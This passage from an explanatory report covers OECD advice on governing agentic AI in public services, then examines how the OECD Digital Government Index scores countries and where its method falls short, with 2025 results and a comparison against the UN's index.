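That paper is about agents in general. The OECD's fullest advice for governments so far is in the 2026 outlook, where it argues that they must control what a system can do as well as the model behind it. They need to set the system's permissions, decide which steps require human approval and keep a record of what it does. Officials and users also need ways to pause, reverse or challenge its actions. The E-Leaders are studying how to apply this, and in June 2026 the OECD listed a separate report on governing with agentic AI as forthcoming.

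The OECD's early example is Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of government AI systems meant to work as a single point of contact. A user could ask it for a new passport, and an agent would deal with the responsible authority while the user confirmed the important steps.

For the child benefit, the harm an agent could do would depend largely on its permissions. An agent that could only read the population register and make payments might pay the wrong parent. If it could also edit the register, it might enter the wrong address for the family while resolving a conflict between two databases, and the insurer and the school would then receive that address. Requiring a person to approve any change to a shared record would prevent many such mistakes, though families with complicated records would have to wait longer for their money.

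## How the Digital Government Index measures the six dimensions

The OECD developed the Digital Government Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1, in response to the Council's 2017 request for indicators. A high score means that a government has most of the policies, institutions and shared systems that the framework calls for. It is much weaker evidence that people use the resulting services or think they are good.

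### From survey answers to a score

Senior digital officials in each government answer a survey of 94 questions. For the 2025 edition, they answered it in the first half of the year, describing policies in place between January 2023 and December 2024. According to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026), the Secretariat then checks that the answers are consistent and that the evidence supports them. If an answer fails these checks, officials can clarify it or send more evidence, and the Secretariat then accepts or amends it. Each government approves its final answers before the OECD calculates the results.

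The survey produces 155 data points per country. Each belongs to one dimension and to one of four facets, which follow the life of a policy. In the data-driven dimension, for example:

- **Strategic approach** includes whether the government has a data strategy.
- **Policy levers** include whether agencies have a formal duty to share data.
- **Implementation** includes how many institutions the data-sharing system covers.
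- **Monitoring** includes how many institutions keep an inventory of their data.

The score for each dimension is a weighted average of its data points, and the overall score is the simple average of the six dimension scores. Each dimension therefore counts for one sixth of the overall score, but individual questions have different weights. According to the weights that the OECD (2024) published with the 2023 edition, a national strategy for AI in the public sector is worth 0.83% of the overall score and a national digital government strategy is worth 0.44%. The digital government strategy counts for less because it belongs to the digital by design dimension, whose weight is split among more questions. The 2025 edition follows the same method.

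The OECD gives a few questions extra weight. One of them, on the use of AI in central government, is worth 2.5%, three times as much as the question on mechanisms for the once-only principle. Both belong to proactiveness, but countries can also earn credit on the AI question for using AI in internal processes and policymaking. A country that paid child benefit automatically from its registers, without AI, could therefore score lower on proactiveness than one whose ministries used AI mainly for internal paperwork.

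Four of the index's questions, together worth about 2.8% of the overall score, concern reach or use. Two are about how many institutions the data-sharing system covers, one is about the share of the population using digital identity, and one is about the share of services that accept it. The other questions are consistent with the OECD's statement that the index does not measure how far particular services are digital or how many people use them.

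The index gives more weight to the governance of digital identity than to its use. Five questions on strategy, leadership and legal framework make up about 2.1% of the overall score, and two questions on use make up 1.3%. The OECD found that 92% of countries have a digital identity strategy. In nine countries more than 90% of the population uses digital identity, but in twelve fewer than half do. A programme like GOV.UK Verify could have earned a fair number of points even while departments were abandoning it.

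### Ireland and Estonia

Ireland and Estonia both scored 0.83 in 2025, with nearly opposite strengths.

| Dimension | Ireland | Estonia | Ireland's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital by design | 0.91 | 0.71 | +0.20 |
| Data-driven public sector | 0.77 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| Government as a platform | 0.88 | 0.81 | +0.07 |
| Open by default | 0.69 | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| User-driven | 0.85 | 0.72 | +0.13 |
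| Proactiveness | 0.86 | 0.92 | −0.06 |
| **Sum** | **4.96** | **4.96** | **0** |
| **Overall score (sum ÷ 6)** | **0.83** | **0.83** | **0** |

In the overall score, strength in one dimension can offset weakness in another. Ireland's lead in digital by design and user-driven services makes up for its weaker results on data and openness, although a good strategy office cannot replace a reliable population register. A government looking for a country to learn from would do better to compare scores on each dimension.

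Estonia's scores also fit poorly with Ubaldi's view of digital by design as the lever for the other foundations. Estonia scores below the OECD average on digital by design (0.71 against 0.75), yet it is among the top three countries for data, openness and proactiveness. Perhaps it needs less central steering now that its shared systems are well established, or the index's questions may not capture how it co-ordinates reform.

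### The 2025 results

The OECD average rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025. Korea came first with 0.95, followed by Australia (0.88) and Portugal (0.86), while Costa Rica scored lowest among members (0.45). The data-driven dimension improved most, from 0.63 to 0.74. Open by default improved least, from 0.53 to 0.59, and remained the weakest.

The average is missing Germany and the United States, two of the OECD's largest economies. It includes Greece, the Slovak Republic and Switzerland, which had no results in 2023. All three scored close to the average, and removing them would change it by less than 0.01.

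An earlier pilot edition, based on a survey from late 2018, also ranked Korea first. The OECD rewrote the survey afterwards, so the pilot scores are not comparable with later ones, and only the 2023 and 2025 scores can so far be used to measure a trend. For the rewrite, a task force of officials from 14 member countries and two partner countries sent more than 400 comments and asked for more emphasis on implementation and monitoring.

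### Strong plans, weaker follow-up

The facets show where governments do well and badly within each dimension. These are the OECD averages for 2025:

| Dimension | Strategic approach | Policy levers | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital by design | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Data-driven public sector | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Government as a platform | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
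| Open by default | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| User-driven | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Proactiveness | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Governments score much better for having a plan than for checking whether it worked. Averaged across the six dimensions, strategic approach rose by 0.08 between 2023 and 2025 and monitoring by only 0.04, so the gap between them grew from about 0.24 to 0.28. (The OECD's 2026 outlook describes strategic approach with the words "from 0.77 to 0.87". These are the lowest and highest dimensions in 2025, as the table shows, and not a rise over time.)

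The low monitoring scores have little effect on a country's overall result because monitoring accounts for only about 16% of it, while strategic approach and policy levers together account for 45%. Monitoring makes up only 9% of the data-driven dimension, which is how that dimension could improve more than any other even though monitoring, its weakest facet, hardly moved from its 2023 score of 0.44.

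The 0.45 also covers less than its label suggests. It is based on two questions, about how many institutions keep data inventories and whether the government assesses the quality of those inventories. A government that evaluates its data policy thoroughly in other ways could therefore still score low. In 2025, more institutions had inventories, but fewer governments assessed their quality.

Even so, the general pattern seems real, because individual survey answers are consistent with it. The OECD reports that 89% of countries have ways to plan and estimate digital spending in advance, but only 25% compare costs with benefits after a project ends. Similarly, 94% have a data strategy, while 62% track its results.

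Much of the "implementation" facet records whether something exists, such as a cybersecurity co-ordinator, a fund for digital projects or a data-sharing system, so a score of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of a plan has reached the public.

### Are the six dimensions really separate?

The OECD ran several statistical tests on the 2025 results and interprets the tests as evidence that the index measures a single underlying concept, digital maturity. The same evidence makes it harder to argue that the index measures six separate things.

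The correlations between the dimensions across countries range from 0.6 to 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that two dimensions rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no such relationship. One dimension statistically accounts for about 36% of the variation in the other at a correlation of 0.6, and about 64% at 0.8.

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely scores on a group of questions vary together, with a maximum of 1. It is between 0.80 and 0.89 for the six dimensions, so a government that does well on one question in a dimension tends to do well on the others. This supports grouping the questions by dimension, but does not show that the dimensions measure different things. In the 2023 edition, the OECD also calculated alpha across the six dimensions, treating each as one question, and got 0.92, higher than for any single dimension.

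Principal component analysis finds the single combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between countries. For the index's six dimensions, that combination accounts for 75.2% of the variation, compared with about 17% if the dimensions were unrelated.

The OECD recalculated the scores with 10,000 different sets of weights for the dimensions, and most countries' scores changed little. Fifteen countries stayed above the average in at least 90% of the trials and 21 stayed below it. Türkiye was one of the exceptions, because it scores 0.69 for proactiveness but 0.25 for openness. The results are reassuring about the choice of equal weights, but they are weaker as independent evidence because changing the weights can't make much difference when a country's six scores are similar. The test also doesn't assess the choice of questions.

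The overlap has several possible causes. According to the framework, good foundations help governments become user-driven and proactive, which would explain some of it. A wealthy, well-run administration may also be good at most things. The survey's design adds to the overlap, because a national digital strategy can earn points in five of the six dimensions, depending on its goals, who helped write it and whether the government publishes its targets. However, these questions are worth only about 5% of the overall score. Each government also describes its own work in all six dimensions.

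The correlations also suggest a different grouping from Ubaldi's foundational and transformational dimensions. In the 2025 data, the two transformational dimensions, user-driven and proactiveness, correlate at 0.8 with each other and with digital by design and government as a platform. The data-driven and open dimensions have somewhat lower correlations, of 0.6 or 0.7. This looks more like a division between running services and managing data, and the pattern is weaker in the 2023 results. With so few countries and correlations rounded to one decimal place, it is only suggestive.

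The six dimensions are still useful for diagnosis, as Ireland and Estonia show. A ministry can act on a low score for openness more easily than on a low score for "maturity". But small differences between a country's scores on the dimensions deserve little weight, and high scores on all six are not six independent pieces of evidence that its government is doing well.

### Self-reporting and reform aimed at the score

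A common criticism of government benchmarks is that governments report on themselves. For the Digital Government Index, the E-Leaders also helped design the survey and approved the method. The OECD replies that it requires evidence, checks answers in two rounds and resolves discrepancies with each country. It also argues that formal approval ensures accuracy and gives governments a shared commitment to the data.

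The checks make it hard for an official to claim credit for a law that does not exist. They are less effective at catching a strategy that exists but that nobody follows, because the document itself is the evidence. Approval by the government concerned does not help either. Asking a sample of agencies and users whether the policy had changed anything would help more. To the officials' credit, their task force asked for more emphasis on monitoring, where governments still score worst.

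Another criticism is that governments start to reform for the sake of the score. A good result is useful publicity. Invest in Denmark's *Denmark ranks among the world's leading digital governments*, for example, presents the country's place in the index to potential investors. Writing a strategy is also usually cheaper and quicker than persuading dozens of agencies to adopt a shared system.

Between one edition and the next, Chile's overall score rose from 0.40 to 0.79 and its user-driven score from 0.38 to 0.90. The OECD says such increases can be read as a significant effort to strengthen policy, and that may well be right. But the index cannot show whether Chileans found their services much easier to use two years later.

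The best defence of the index is that it is meant to influence governments. If governments earn points for useful work, such as testing with users or auditing algorithms, those that chase points will still do some good. This defence works for questions about practice but poorly for questions about documents, so its strength depends on how the OECD divides the points between them.

### What the UN measures instead

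The United Nations' E-Government Development Index covers some of what the OECD index leaves out. It combines the scope and quality of online services with telecommunications infrastructure and human capital (broadly, people's education and skills). The 2026 edition covers 194 countries, including Germany and the United States, and also ranks Korea first, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026).

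Finland is in the top ten of the UN's index but scores 0.63 in the OECD's, below the average of 0.70. It may offer good online services without having all the strategies and formal requirements that the OECD looks for. The UN result does not prove this, because two of the index's three components describe a country's networks and population more than its government. By contrast, Portugal ranks third in the OECD's index but is outside the UN's top ten.
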